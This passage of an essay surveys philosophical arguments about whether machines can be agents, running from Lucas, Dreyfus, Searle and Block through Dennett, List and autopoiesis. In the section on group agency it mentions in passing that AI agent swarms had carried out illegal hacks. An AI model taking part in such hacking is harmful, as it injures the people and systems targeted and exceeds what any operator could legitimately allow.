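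Bedau's main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. Five living cells in the right arrangement form a "glider", which moves diagonally across the grid for ever. Another group of five, the R pentomino, throws off gliders and debris in all directions, and nobody knew whether it would keep growing until someone ran it and found that it settles down after 1,103 steps. Conway also proved that gliders can act as the signals in a working computer. A big enough grid could therefore play checkers, even though the rule for the cells contains nothing about checkers.

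We can derive everything a program will do by running it, given the code, the inputs and any random numbers it uses. Its behaviour is therefore never strongly emergent, however surprising it becomes, and a supercritical computer would still be a machine in Lucas's sense. So Lucas needed another argument to show that such a machine could not have a mind.

He also overlooked the possibility that basic laws of nature could connect experience to a computer without altering any of its outputs. The machine would then have a mind even though every movement it made followed from its parts. Chalmers thinks that the state of a person's brain fixes what they experience through laws of this kind, which physics does not include, and that consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence. Bedau calls strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic", but he is criticising a version in which the emergent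 property acts on the parts, and Chalmers's view of consciousness does not require that.

Agency may depend only on patterns in the way a system's parts work together. If beliefs and desires are such patterns, a program could have them, just as a grid of cells in Conway's Game of Life can have gliders. Complexity would then matter because simple programs can't contain the right patterns. Lucas, Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle each argued that this could not work.

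### Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem

Lucas relied on a theorem about formal systems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system has fixed starting assumptions (axioms) and fixed rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed how to write, for any formal system that covers simple arithmetic, a formula that amounts to "This formula is unprovable in the system". If the system proved the formula, the formula would be false, and the system could also prove its opposite. A consistent system cannot do both, so the formula is unprovable and therefore true.

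Lucas's argument runs as follows:

1. A machine has a limited number of kinds of operation and built-in assumptions. We can write these down as rules and axioms, so every machine corresponds to a formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a Gödel formula that it cannot produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the formula is true.
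4. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so no machine is a complete model of the human mind.

Making the machine more complicated does not help. An engineer can add the missing formula as a new axiom, but that makes a different machine with a Gödel formula of its own. Even if the engineer programmed the machine to add all such formulas automatically, the enlarged system would still have one it could not prove.

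Turing had already considered this kind of objection. He replied that a person who caught out one machine could feel superior only to that machine, and that another might be cleverer still. Lucas had a good answer. He was not claiming superiority, but arguing that anyone who says the mind is a machine has to name a machine that matches it, and that a single difference shows the named machine does not match.

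The usual reply to Lucas, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1960, is an objection to step 3. Gödel proved only that the formula is true *if* the system is consistent, and a machine can generally prove that much about itself. To do better than the machine, a person has to know that it is consistent. Mathematicians are confident that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but Lucas needs the same knowledge about any machine that someone might propose as a model of the whole human mind. Nobody could read billions of lines of code and see that they will never lead to a contradiction. For this reason, the argument is widely agreed to fail, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*.

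Lucas had discussed the problem of inconsistency with Putnam before he published. He admitted that people contradict themselves, but thought these were mistakes rather than "set policies", because we withdraw one of the statements when we notice the contradiction. He also argued that sane people are not willing to assert just anything, whereas an inconsistent system can prove any statement. In his view, we have to assume we are consistent in order to think.

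This shows that people try to be consistent, not that they succeed. Lucas himself mentioned the natural idea that every condition picks out a set of things. Mathematicians relied on it, without asserting that 0 equals 1, until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1901. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* also describes C. H. Whiteley's reply, which uses the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but this hardly shows that Lucas is a machine and the rest of us are not. In 1967, Paul Benacerraf drew the more modest conclusion from Gödel's theorem that each of us may be a machine, but one too complicated for us to find out which.

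Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, argues that ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency in the sense that the mathematician David Hilbert intended. For each number, arithmetic can prove that the number does not encode a derivation of 0 = 1, and it can also prove that a certain procedure will always find such a proof. Gödel's formula covers all numbers at once and remains unprovable. Artemov thinks this dismantles Lucas's argument. It does undermine Lucas's remark that a machine could never conclude that it was consistent, but Lucas's main argument uses Gödel's formula, which the machine still can't prove. Putnam's objection is therefore more damaging.

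Even if the argument from Gödel's theorem succeeded, it would show only that people are not machines. It would leave open whether a machine could act, since a cat can act without being able to assert a Gödel formula.

### What the proofs of 2026 bear on

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely tied to the prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's language model. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) describes this as when people realised that AI had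 overtaken them at perhaps the hardest kind of mental work.

Results like this one now make it very hard to argue that a machine can "never do anything really new", which is how Turing put one version of Lovelace's objection. Alpöge took part in the work, but by his own account Claude was far ahead of him near the end.

Lucas could accept all of it. He wrote that machines might do better than people in nearly every respect, and his argument requires only that each machine have one formula it cannot prove. A machine's proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that the hypothesis was not that machine's formula. But the proof is hard to reconcile with his picture of people who stand outside the system and see the truth. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, points out that no human has read it through, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is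 true".

### Dreyfus on skill and relevance

Dreyfus (1965), a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined existing programs in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation. He blamed much of the optimism about AI on the belief that intelligent activities "differ only in their degree of complexity". If that were true, a program that managed simple tasks would only need to be made more complex to manage hard ones. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. By 1960 the best-known chess program, which Simon had helped to write, had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, with poor results.

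Dreyfus saw early success lead to unexpected difficulty each time. He thought this was because people do things that programs can only replace with clumsier methods. A chess master notices that one side of the board looks promising before working out any moves, whereas a program searches through moves using rules of thumb. Someone solving a problem sees which features are essential, whereas a program uses trial and error. People also understand an ambiguous sentence from its context without listing all its possible meanings.

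Dreyfus's best argument, from *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), is about relevance. One example is the sentence "The box was in the pen", which the translation researcher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had made famous. It comes from a story about a child looking for a toy box. A reader knows that the pen is a playpen because toy boxes do not fit inside writing pens. A programmer can add a fact about the size of boxes, but any number of other facts might matter to the next sentence, so the program also needs a rule for picking out the relevant ones. Which rule to use depends on the situation, so the program needs another rule for recognising situations, and so on. Adding rules and facts makes the problem worse because the program has more to choose from. Dreyfus believed that people avoid this regress because they are already in a situation, with bodies and needs that make some things matter to them.

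Turing had addressed a simpler version of Dreyfus's regress in 1950. He agreed that nobody can write rules of conduct for every case, such as what a driver should do if a traffic light shows red and green together. But he distinguished rules of conduct, such as "Stop if you see red lights", from laws of nature, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". People's bodies may obey laws of nature even if people follow no complete set of rules. A computer might then calculate what the nerve cells do without containing any rules about boxes or pens. Dreyfus's regress threatens programs whose rules are about facts and situations, but not obviously a program whose rules are about cells.

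The mathematician Seymour Papert, also at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied angrily in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He accused Dreyfus of treating the failure of one algorithm as proof that no algorithm could work. He also distrusted Dreyfus's appeals to how thinking feels, arguing that experience is a poor guide to mechanism. A clear blue sky, for example, looks smooth even though the retina that detects it is a mosaic of separate cells. Papert further objected that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about every possible digital computer from the "puny machines" of the 1950s, without asking what one with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. He also mentioned, with some relish, that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus.

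Dreyfus and Papert were each partly right. The US government largely gave up on machine translation after a critical report in 1966, and decades of writing rules by hand never produced a program with ordinary common sense. The methods that eventually worked were closer to Turing's child machine. A neural network starts with random weights, and training adjusts them until its outputs improve. Today's language models correctly interpret the sentence about the box in the pen, though nobody wrote them a rule about which facts are relevant. But they run on digital computers, which Dreyfus had said would not be enough, and they needed far more computing capacity than anyone had in 1965, as Papert had suggested they might.

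In the 1992 edition of his book, retitled *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus agreed that neural networks avoid the regress of rules, but doubted that a network without a human-like body and needs would generalise from its examples as people do. Language models have since learned from text alone to generalise well enough for a great deal of human work. This does not refute his idea that things matter to people because they have needs, but that idea is no longer a prediction about what programs will fail to do.

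### The Chinese Room

Lucas's argument is about which outputs a computer can produce, and *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) classifies it that way. Searle, an American philosopher, was willing to grant that a computer could produce any output. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), he argued against what he named "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program would literally have a mind.

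Searle imagines being locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in characters, and the book tells him which characters to pass back, based only on their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside are asking questions in Chinese, and the book is a program for answering them. With a good enough book, his answers look like those of a native speaker, yet he doesn't understand a word. He has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, so Searle concludes that the computer would not understand Chinese either.

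He later set the argument out with explicit premises, roughly like this:

1. Programs are purely formal. They specify what to do with symbols by the symbols' shapes.
2. Minds have contents. Thoughts are about things.
3. Handling symbols by their shapes is not enough to make them mean anything.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

Searle held that a computer's symbols have meaning only in the way that words on a menu do. The word "hamburger" on a menu is about food only because people who read English use it that way. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. A hungry person's desire for a hamburger, by contrast, is about food regardless of how anyone else interprets it. Searle's view is a more general form of Samuel's claim that a machine's intentions are its programmer's. Searle also warned against taking convenient descriptions literally. The Internet Encyclopedia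 of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes his example of water, which we can describe as trying to find the quickest way down a hill. If Searle is right, a program has no beliefs or desires of its own, and it cannot be an agent if agents need them.

The most popular objection to Searle's argument, the systems reply, is that the man is only one component, like a computer's processor, and the whole system of man, rule book and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

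This answer probably doesn't work. Suppose someone asks in Chinese how old the speaker is. The rules might produce the reply "34", along with a consistent life story in Shanghai, while the man is 60 and comes from Denver. If anyone understands the question, it isn't him, so supporters of the systems reply would expect him not to understand it. They still have to give a reason to think that anyone does, and the man's ignorance does not settle that either way.

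The robot reply puts the program in a robot with cameras and limbs, so that its symbol for hamburgers is connected to actual hamburgers. Searle answered that the man could sit inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives would come from a camera and some that he sends would move the legs, but they would all be meaningless shapes to him. Searle also pointed out that anyone who gives this reply concedes that a program is not enough by itself. This matters less for agency than for strong AI, because a robot that runs a program is still an algorithmic system. The concession allows that such a robot could have real beliefs and desires if it had the right connections to the world.

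Complexity could make a difference only to Searle's third premise, that manipulating formal symbols is not enough for meaning. Programs are formal however long they are, and the second premise is about minds in general. Searle defends the third by arguing that a longer rule book would only give the man in the Chinese room more shapes to look up. But our reaction to the room may depend on how small and slow we imagine it to be. A language model with 100 billion weights does around 200 billion multiplications and additions for each word or piece of a word it produces. A man doing one per second would take more than 6,000 years to pass out a single character.

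The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made this point with a parody in *Scientific American* in 1990. A critic tries to refute the theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves by moving a magnet about in a dark room. He sees no glow and concludes that electromagnetic forces are not enough for light. The magnet does produce waves, but it would have to move back and forth hundreds of trillions of times a second for anyone to see them. Searle replied that forces have physical effects that can explain light, while formal symbols have no effects of their own. But a running program is a physical process, in which one pattern of voltages causes another. The parody shows that the room is weak evidence for the third premise, but it gives no reason to think the premise is false.

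Searle consistently held that organisation would not give a program understanding. He considered a system of water pipes whose valves open and close in exactly the pattern of a Chinese speaker's nerve cells, with a man turning the taps. It would copy the brain's organisation in every relevant detail, but Searle said that it would understand nothing because it lacked the brain's causal powers. He never explained what those powers were, so it is hard to know what would count as a machine having them. His critics pointed out that no single nerve cell understands Chinese either, even though the speaker does.

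Searle's argument has survived the progress of AI because it never implied that AI would fail. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) makes fun of "stochastic parrots", a phrase from 2021 that people use to dismiss language models as systems that string words together without meaning. Someone who agrees with Searle can accept the proof and still describe the models that way.

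### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine to test whether behaviour is enough for a mind, without assuming anything about meaning. Turing had briefly considered a machine that tries to pass his test by playing a recording of someone reading a sonnet, and thought a few searching questions would expose it. Block imagined a machine with so complete a collection of recordings that no question would expose it.

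Block imagined a Turing test that lasts an hour. Programmers write out every sensible conversation that could take place in that time and store them all. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After the judge's second remark, it finds one that begins with the three lines so far, and so on. The machine can discuss poetry, complain about its health and change its mind, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking when they decided what to write down. If he is right, two systems can respond identically to anything anyone says to them even though only one is intelligent, and the difference must lie in how they produce their replies.

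Nobody could build such a machine. If the judge makes 50 remarks and has 1,000 to choose from each time, the table has to cover 10<sup>150</sup> conversations, and the observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Block was asking only whether good conversation and intelligence are the same thing, and an impossible machine is enough for that, though some critics think the impossibility makes the example worthless. But the size of the table does affect what we should infer from real conversations. A machine that can keep one up for an hour must be working out its answers in some way, because it can't have stored them all. Its behaviour is therefore good evidence of some internal organisation, though it doesn't show whether that organisation amounts to belief or desire.

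The table also separates size from organisation more clearly than the chess table does. If the test lasts two hours instead of one, the number of conversations rises from 10<sup>150</sup> to 10<sup>300</sup>, and the machine becomes far bigger without becoming any more like a mind. Each entry is still independent of the rest, so editing one changes the machine's reply at only one point in one conversation. Samuel's checkers program was tiny by comparison, but raising the value it gave to a captured piece would have changed its play in thousands of positions, making it favour captures more in all of them.

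## Agency as what best explains behaviour, 1971 to 2026

When Block described his lookup machine, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett had been defending nearly the opposite view for ten years. Dennett used the term "intentional system" for any system whose behaviour people can reliably predict by treating it as having beliefs and desires, "whatever its innards", as he put it in *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988). Block's machine would qualify, and so would a good chess program, Dennett's favourite example.

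### Three ways to predict a chess program

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagined a chess player trying to predict a computer opponent's next move. He described three strategies for doing this, which he called stances.

A player who takes the physical stance predicts the computer's move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the energy through the circuits until the computer prints a move. This would work in principle, but there are too many variables for anyone to do it. People mostly use the physical stance when something breaks down. For example, someone who knows no chess can predict that an unplugged computer will not reply.

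Someone who takes the design stance ignores a machine's physics and predicts its behaviour from what each part is supposed to do. If they have a copy of the program, they can follow its instructions by hand and arrive at the same move as the machine, as long as it doesn't break. People take the same stance towards a typewriter when they expect the bell to ring near the margin.

By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complicated for their own designers to predict in this way, but Dennett's third strategy, the intentional stance, still worked. The player assumes that the program is well designed for winning, considers what information it has about the board, and works out the most sensible move. If the program's queen is under attack and can escape without loss, an opponent who knows nothing about the code can be fairly confident that the queen will move. Such predictions fail if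 the program has a flaw, or if the player can't tell which move is best. The second problem is now routine, since even grandmasters often can't name the move that a modern chess program will choose, although they can safely predict that it will beat them.

Dennett thought it was a small step from saying that a chess program has information and goals to saying that it has beliefs and desires. His 1971 definition required only that people could explain and predict the program's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it, and he did not claim that it really had them. Someone who preferred to say "belief-analogues" would make exactly the same predictions. The choice of stance was practical, so the same person could treat the computer as a rational opponent during a game and as a machine when repairing it. Anyone was free to reject the intentional stance towards the computer and "accept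 its checkmates". Ten years later Dennett made the bolder claim that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense of the word.

Dennett wrote that a physical system can be "so complex, and yet so organized" that people have to treat it as rational to predict it. Its complexity makes the physical and design stances impractical for prediction, while its organisation makes the intentional stance work. A hurricane is also too complex for simple mechanical prediction, but attributing desires to it does not help anyone forecast its path.

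### Real patterns

If having beliefs depends on whether someone finds it useful to attribute them, beliefs might be as arbitrary as constellations, which depend on where people stand and which stars they choose to connect. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tried to show that attributions of belief are not arbitrary.

Dennett began with some simple pictures. Each has 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, which form black and white stripes ten dots wide. Random noise then changes the colour of some dots. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). If there is little noise, a description like "stripes ten dots wide, except for dots 57, 88 and so on" is shorter. Dennett proposed that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

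According to information theory, if each dot has a 1% chance of being the wrong colour, specifying the exceptions takes about 73 bits on average. At 10% it takes about 420, and at 25% about 730. At 50% it takes all 900, so mentioning the stripes saves nothing. By Dennett's test, the stripes are then no longer there, even if the program that made the picture started by drawing them. Observers do not create such patterns but can miss them, and creatures with different senses might notice some that people overlook.

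Dennett then turned to Conway's Game of Life, in which a large enough grid could play chess against itself. The grid would need about 10<sup>13</sup> cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide. One observer might predict the next move by applying Conway's rule to trillions of cells for hundreds of thousands of steps. Another, who had realised that the grid was playing chess, could look for White's best move. The second observer would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or a stray glider might damage it, but would need far less computation. This shortcut would exist even if nobody noticed the chess. The grid contains only cells that follow one rule, so if it is correct to say that the grid is trying to win, trying to win does not require anything else.

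Dennett's practical test for a real pattern was whether people could get rich by betting on it. He observed that nobody has done this with astrology.

Dennett also conceded that there might be no deeper fact about which of two successful theories describes a person's real beliefs, which troubles many readers. In his example, Brown and Jones each have a theory of what their acquaintance Ella believes and wants. Both theories predict her behaviour well over the years, but they sometimes differ, perhaps even on whether she will kill herself, and each man attributes his own theory's failures to noise. Without a deeper fact to settle it, the choice between the theories would be "up to the observer".

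The philosopher Jerry Fodor held a stronger kind of realism. He thought that we can predict people from their beliefs because their brains contain sentence-like structures that carry those beliefs. If so, examining Ella's brain closely enough would show whether Brown or Jones was right. Dennett replied that Fodor might be right, but that the success of our predictions does not show it, because a regular pattern in behaviour can be the combined effect of many small processes, none of which resembles the pattern.

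### Thermostats and observers

Critics have long complained that Dennett's account counts far too many things as agents. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, gives the standard example of a thermostat described as closing its switch because it perceives that the temperature is below 65 degrees and wants it to be 65. This description predicts the thermostat's behaviour perfectly. One could go further and say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there.

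Dennett ruled out the lectern because attributing beliefs to it tells us nothing we did not already know. The same reasoning rules out Searle's water, because gravity already explains why it runs downhill. The thermostat is harder to dismiss, and Dennett accepted it as an extremely simple case of a system with beliefs. He pointed out that little about the device ties its "beliefs" to temperature in particular. An engineer could connect it to a float and a valve, and it would control the water level in a tank without any internal changes. If it could also detect shivering people and open windows, and order fuel, far fewer such substitutions would work. Dennett thought that such a device would develop through a long series of improvements, with no magic moment at which it began to have real beliefs.

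Bennett proposed a sharper test, on which a mental explanation is justified when it unites behaviour that a mechanical explanation would leave unconnected. A thermostat fails because all its behaviour comes from one simple mechanism, so a mechanical explanation already covers everything that the mental one does. But a hungry animal may dig, climb, follow a smell or push open a lid, and different senses set off each of these. Bennett could not believe that physiology would reveal anything these movements had in common that they did not share with movements unrelated to food. Saying that the animal is looking for food does unite them, so the animal passes the test, and a robot could too.

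One remaining complaint is that this account makes agency depend on the observer. In *Really Real Patterns* (2022), the philosopher Tyler Millhouse proposes a stricter criterion, which measures how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having a given pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short computer program can do the interpreting. Someone could match the leaves of a tree to the moves of a famous chess game, but only by listing the matches one at a time, so the game would come from the list and not from the tree. For the chess-playing grid, one fairly compact code translates cells into moves in game after game. The criterion answers the worry that an ingenious observer could find beliefs anywhere, but it may not settle the dispute over Ella, since both theories of her might meet it.

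### Agency at a chosen level

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) wanted to be able to say that a program had done good or evil without first deciding whether it had a mind, an approach they called "mind-less morality". They defined an agent by three properties, without mentioning beliefs. A system is interactive if it changes state in response to a stimulus, autonomous if it can change state without one, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes. An agent has all three properties at a given "level of abstraction", which is the set of features an observer has chosen to track.

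Samuel's checkers program shows why the level matters. An opponent who tracks only the board will find that the program answers the same position differently from one month to the next, as if it had changed its rules, so at that level it is adaptable. A programmer who also tracks the weights sees one fixed procedure that adjusts some numbers. Because the rules never change at this level, the program is not an agent there. Once somebody has chosen a level, whether a system meets the conditions is a matter of fact. But the conditions do not determine which level to choose, and a manufacturer who wanted to deny that its product was an agent could pick a different level from a regulator who wanted to show that it was.

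Floridi and Sanders define morality in a similar way. An observer sets a threshold on some of the features at the chosen level, and an agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it. A program that controls a drug pump could therefore be evil in this sense if it exceeded a maximum dose. Floridi and Sanders did not conclude from this that the program would be responsible.

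In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), van Lier objected that this notion of an agent is too broad to explain anything. She quotes a definition from the 2004 paper on which an agent is any system that initiates a change in its environment. Floridi and Sanders themselves wrote that on this definition "there is no difference between Jan and an earthquake", Jan being a person. Van Lier thinks we might as well call both causes. This is a little unfair, because Floridi and Sanders used the definition only as a starting point, and an earthquake fails their full set of three conditions because it does not change the rules it follows. But a spam filter that retrains itself overnight could meet all three. Van Lier wants the word "agent" to separate systems that act autonomously from systems that are merely automated, and the three conditions do not do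 this.

Van Lier's alternative, which she takes from the philosopher Helen Steward, is that an agent is something that things can be "up to". An animal has to eat, but it can settle when to eat and which way to go to find food. Van Lier adds that an agent has stable habits, which come from the kind of thing it is, its history and its surroundings, but can always depart from them. Her example is a self-driving laboratory, in which an AI system designs chemistry experiments and a robot carries them out. The laboratory works without a researcher, but its designers have often fixed how it chooses experiments, so one could also describe it as automation at a higher level.

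It is hard to test whether a system "can always depart" from its habits. A program that occasionally picks an option at random would also depart from them, but few people would say the randomness made the choice more its own. Van Lier leaves open whether the randomness in a language model's choice of words helps make the model an agent.

### List's three conditions for free will

The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that free will does not require unpredictability. He always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants, and his friends can predict this because they know his preferences, but he still has a choice each time. He counts a system as having free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternative possibilities to choose from, and has causal control over what it does. This is much less than many people mean by free will. It does not require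 the power to break the laws of nature, and List does not think it implies consciousness or moral responsibility.

List defines an intentional agent as one that pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs, which represent how things are, and desires, which represent how they are to be. He rejects the objection that an AI system is just an algorithm, and that beliefs and desires are only a convenient way of talking about it. He argues that a correct description at a low level does not make a higher-level one false. A person is also a collection of cells exchanging chemical signals, but nobody could explain an election in those terms. He adds that a system trained only to produce good outputs may develop states that work as beliefs, because representing the world accurately helps it produce those outputs. Whether a particular system has such states is largely a question for experiments.

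List bases his argument for alternative possibilities on how we explain choices. A political scientist who explains a vote assumes that the voter could have chosen any of several parties, compared them in some way, and picked one as a result. Without those options, there would be no choice to explain. So anyone who explains an AI system's behaviour as a choice assumes that it had alternatives.

List argues that a computer running a deterministic program can have alternatives, even though its exact state fixes what it does next, because what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose a delivery robot is at a crossroads, and a description of its beliefs and goals fits two exact electrical states, one leading to a left turn and the other to a right turn. Only one turn is possible given the robot's exact state, but both are possible given only the description of its beliefs and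 goals. List thinks the robot really could turn either way if that description belongs to our best explanation of the robot.

A tossed coin has alternatives in the same sense, which weakens this argument. The usual description of a toss allows either heads or tails, even if the exact speed and angle of the throw determine the result. List can reply that nobody explains the coin's behaviour by its goals. But that reply relies on the first condition, intentional agency, to distinguish choices from coin tosses.

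Causal control means that a system's beliefs, goals or intentions make the difference to what it does. List uses two tests, and his intention to vote "yes" in a committee passes both. His arm would not have gone up without that intention, and it would still have gone up if he had the same intention in slightly different circumstances. His exact brain state fails the first test, because his arm would also have gone up if a few nerve cells had fired differently. Likewise, changing the delivery robot's stored destination changes its route, while thousands of tiny changes in its voltages make no difference, so the destination is a better candidate for the cause than the robot's exact electrical state. But the dial on a thermostat also passes these tests, so this condition depends on the first condition to exclude very simple devices.

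The most important difference between List and Dennett is how they treat usefulness. For Dennett, being usefully predictable from the intentional stance is what makes something an intentional system. List treats that usefulness as evidence of agency, and compares it to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but isn't what the ability consists in. Physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much, and List thinks we should believe in a system's agency for the same kind of reason. Block's lookup machine would still be an intentional system on Dennett's definition after someone opened it and found the table, but on List's view the table could outweigh the evidence from its conversation.

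List uses the same idea to deny free will to thermostats and chess computers. He would attribute free will to a system only if treating it as a chooser explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives do. A mechanical account of a thermostat is simple and complete. He says that a chess computer can also be described adequately without treating it as an agent, as a fixed function from each board position to the next.

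List is right about the thermostat, but the chess computer is a more doubtful case. There are more than 10<sup>40</sup> legal chess positions, so nobody could write the function out as a table. The practical way to specify it is to say that the program picks the move that scores best, and List concedes in a footnote that this arguably keeps the idea of choice. Dennett thought in 1971 that chess programs, though far weaker than today's, could already be predicted only in intentional terms. List accepts that a system might qualify as an agent if it is so complex that non-intentional explanations are "practically infeasible", and by that standard a strong chess program has a good claim to agency. Computer scientists have since tried to replace such judgements with numerical measures of agency.

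### Groups and swarms

List had already used a similar argument for organisations. In *Group Agency* (2011), he and the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that some companies, courts and states are agents in their own right. A well-known voting puzzle helps explain why. Three judges must decide whether a firm owes compensation, which it does if it had a valid contract and broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Owes compensation? |
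|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority view is inconsistent even though each judge is consistent. To rule consistently, the court has to go against the majority of its members on at least one question. If it votes on the first two questions and accepts what follows, it orders the firm to pay although two of the three judges think the firm owes nothing. The court's position depends on its members and its procedures, but it is not simply what most of them think. List and Pettit took this as a reason to treat some groups as having attitudes of their own.

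In October 2026 List discussed how this might apply to "swarms", large numbers of AI agents that work together. In *Q&A*, an interview for the newsletter *AI Policy Perspectives*, Franklin and Rachman (2026) asked him about group agency after a year in which swarms had solved mathematical problems and carried out illegal hacks. He said that any agent must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to interact with its environment in pursuit of them. A crowd moving through a square may have surprising properties as a whole, but it is not a group agent. Companies can be group agents, and List called groups of this kind arguably the first artificial agents humans made.

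He also mentioned a study by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, who took students' answers to multiple-choice exams and invented an extra student. This student always gave the most popular answer in the class, and did much better on average than the real ones. List explained this with Condorcet's jury theorem, which applies most simply to yes-or-no questions. If each voter is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority in a group of three is right about 65% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98%.

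A swarm can therefore be much more competent than its members without being an agent. Miller's extra student had no goals and existed only in his calculations. The theorem also gives less reason to expect this gain in competence from copies of one AI model, because they are likely to make the same mistakes. A swarm would provide better evidence of group agency if it kept a common goal and a shared record of its situation, and changed its members' tasks when the plan failed. If it kept pursuing the same goal while members came and went, the goal would be hard to explain as any one member's.

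When a company causes harm and no employee is to blame, a court can make the company itself pay. List described similar "responsibility gaps" for AI systems, where people may be unable to trace harm to any one person. Corporate law offers a partial model for closing these gaps, since a court can take a company's assets but it is unclear what the equivalent would be for an AI system.

### Coherence among goals

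The judges needed a procedure to keep their rulings consistent, and a single system with several goals has a similar problem. Shea (2025) argues in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* that realist accounts of AI agency have mostly overlooked this problem.

Accounts based on behaviour require some coherence from the start. Dennett said in 1971 that attributing beliefs to a system is pointless unless we also assume it is rational, because otherwise we could never rule out that it would do "something utterly stupid". A system whose actions constantly undid one another would show no pattern an observer could use, so it would not count as an intentional system.

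A realist looks inside the system for states that represent goals and for processes that work out how to achieve them. A system could have both and still undermine itself. For example, a program that manages a company's files might have one goal of keeping storage costs low and another of keeping everything backed up. At noon it deletes the backups to pursue the first goal, at one o'clock it makes them all again to pursue the second, and at two it deletes them again. Its goals are stored in its memory, and it plans each step well, but over the day it achieves neither goal. The program would still satisfy a realist theory that requires only representations and planning.

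Shea does not take this as a reason to abandon realism. He thinks realists should add coherence to their list, as one dimension along which a system can be more or less of an agent. Perfect coherence would be too much to ask, since people are often inconsistent, but they do have ways of weighing their goals against each other. For example, someone at a buffet who wants to eat a lot, but also wants her friends to think well of her, has to strike a fairly steady balance between the two. If she changed her mind with every plate, she would achieve neither goal.

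Shea also argues that the need for such mechanisms grows as a system becomes more sophisticated. A thermostat has only one target, so it has nothing to trade off. A system that can form many goals and pursue them in many ways has far more opportunities to interfere with its own pursuits. Engineers who want to build agents would then have to design or train them to keep their goals in balance, as well as to plan better.

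## The argument that only self-producing systems have purposes, 1974 to 2026

Some biologists and philosophers think that every program pursues only what people want, even if it keeps all its goals in balance. On their view, purposes begin with living things, which must keep rebuilding themselves or stop existing. A bacterium would therefore have purposes of its own, which the best AI systems of 2026 would lack however complex they are.

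### A cell that makes its own parts

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela wanted to define life without just listing its features. Such lists often include reproduction, but mules are alive and hardly ever reproduce. Varela, Maturana and Uribe's *Autopoiesis* (1974) defined a living thing as a network of processes that keeps producing the parts that carry out those processes, including the boundary that holds them together. "Autopoiesis" comes from the Greek for "self" and "making".

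In a cell, metabolism turns food into proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only if conditions inside the cell stay within narrow limits. The membrane maintains those conditions by letting some substances in and pumping others out, and it is made of fats and proteins that the metabolism produced. If any of these processes fails, the others soon stop. A car factory, by contrast, makes cars, while other factories make its robots. The *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica* applies "allopoiesis", the companion term to *autopoiesis*, to systems whose operation results in something other than their own upkeep.

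Maturana and Varela did not at first think that producing themselves gave living things purposes. In a 1973 book, they described organisms as machines without purposes and attributed talk of purpose to the people observing them. Varela later changed his mind. In an article published in 2002, after his death, he and the philosopher Andreas Weber argued that organisms do have purposes, because their own existence is always at stake. Weber and Varela drew heavily on Hans Jonas, the critic of cybernetics.

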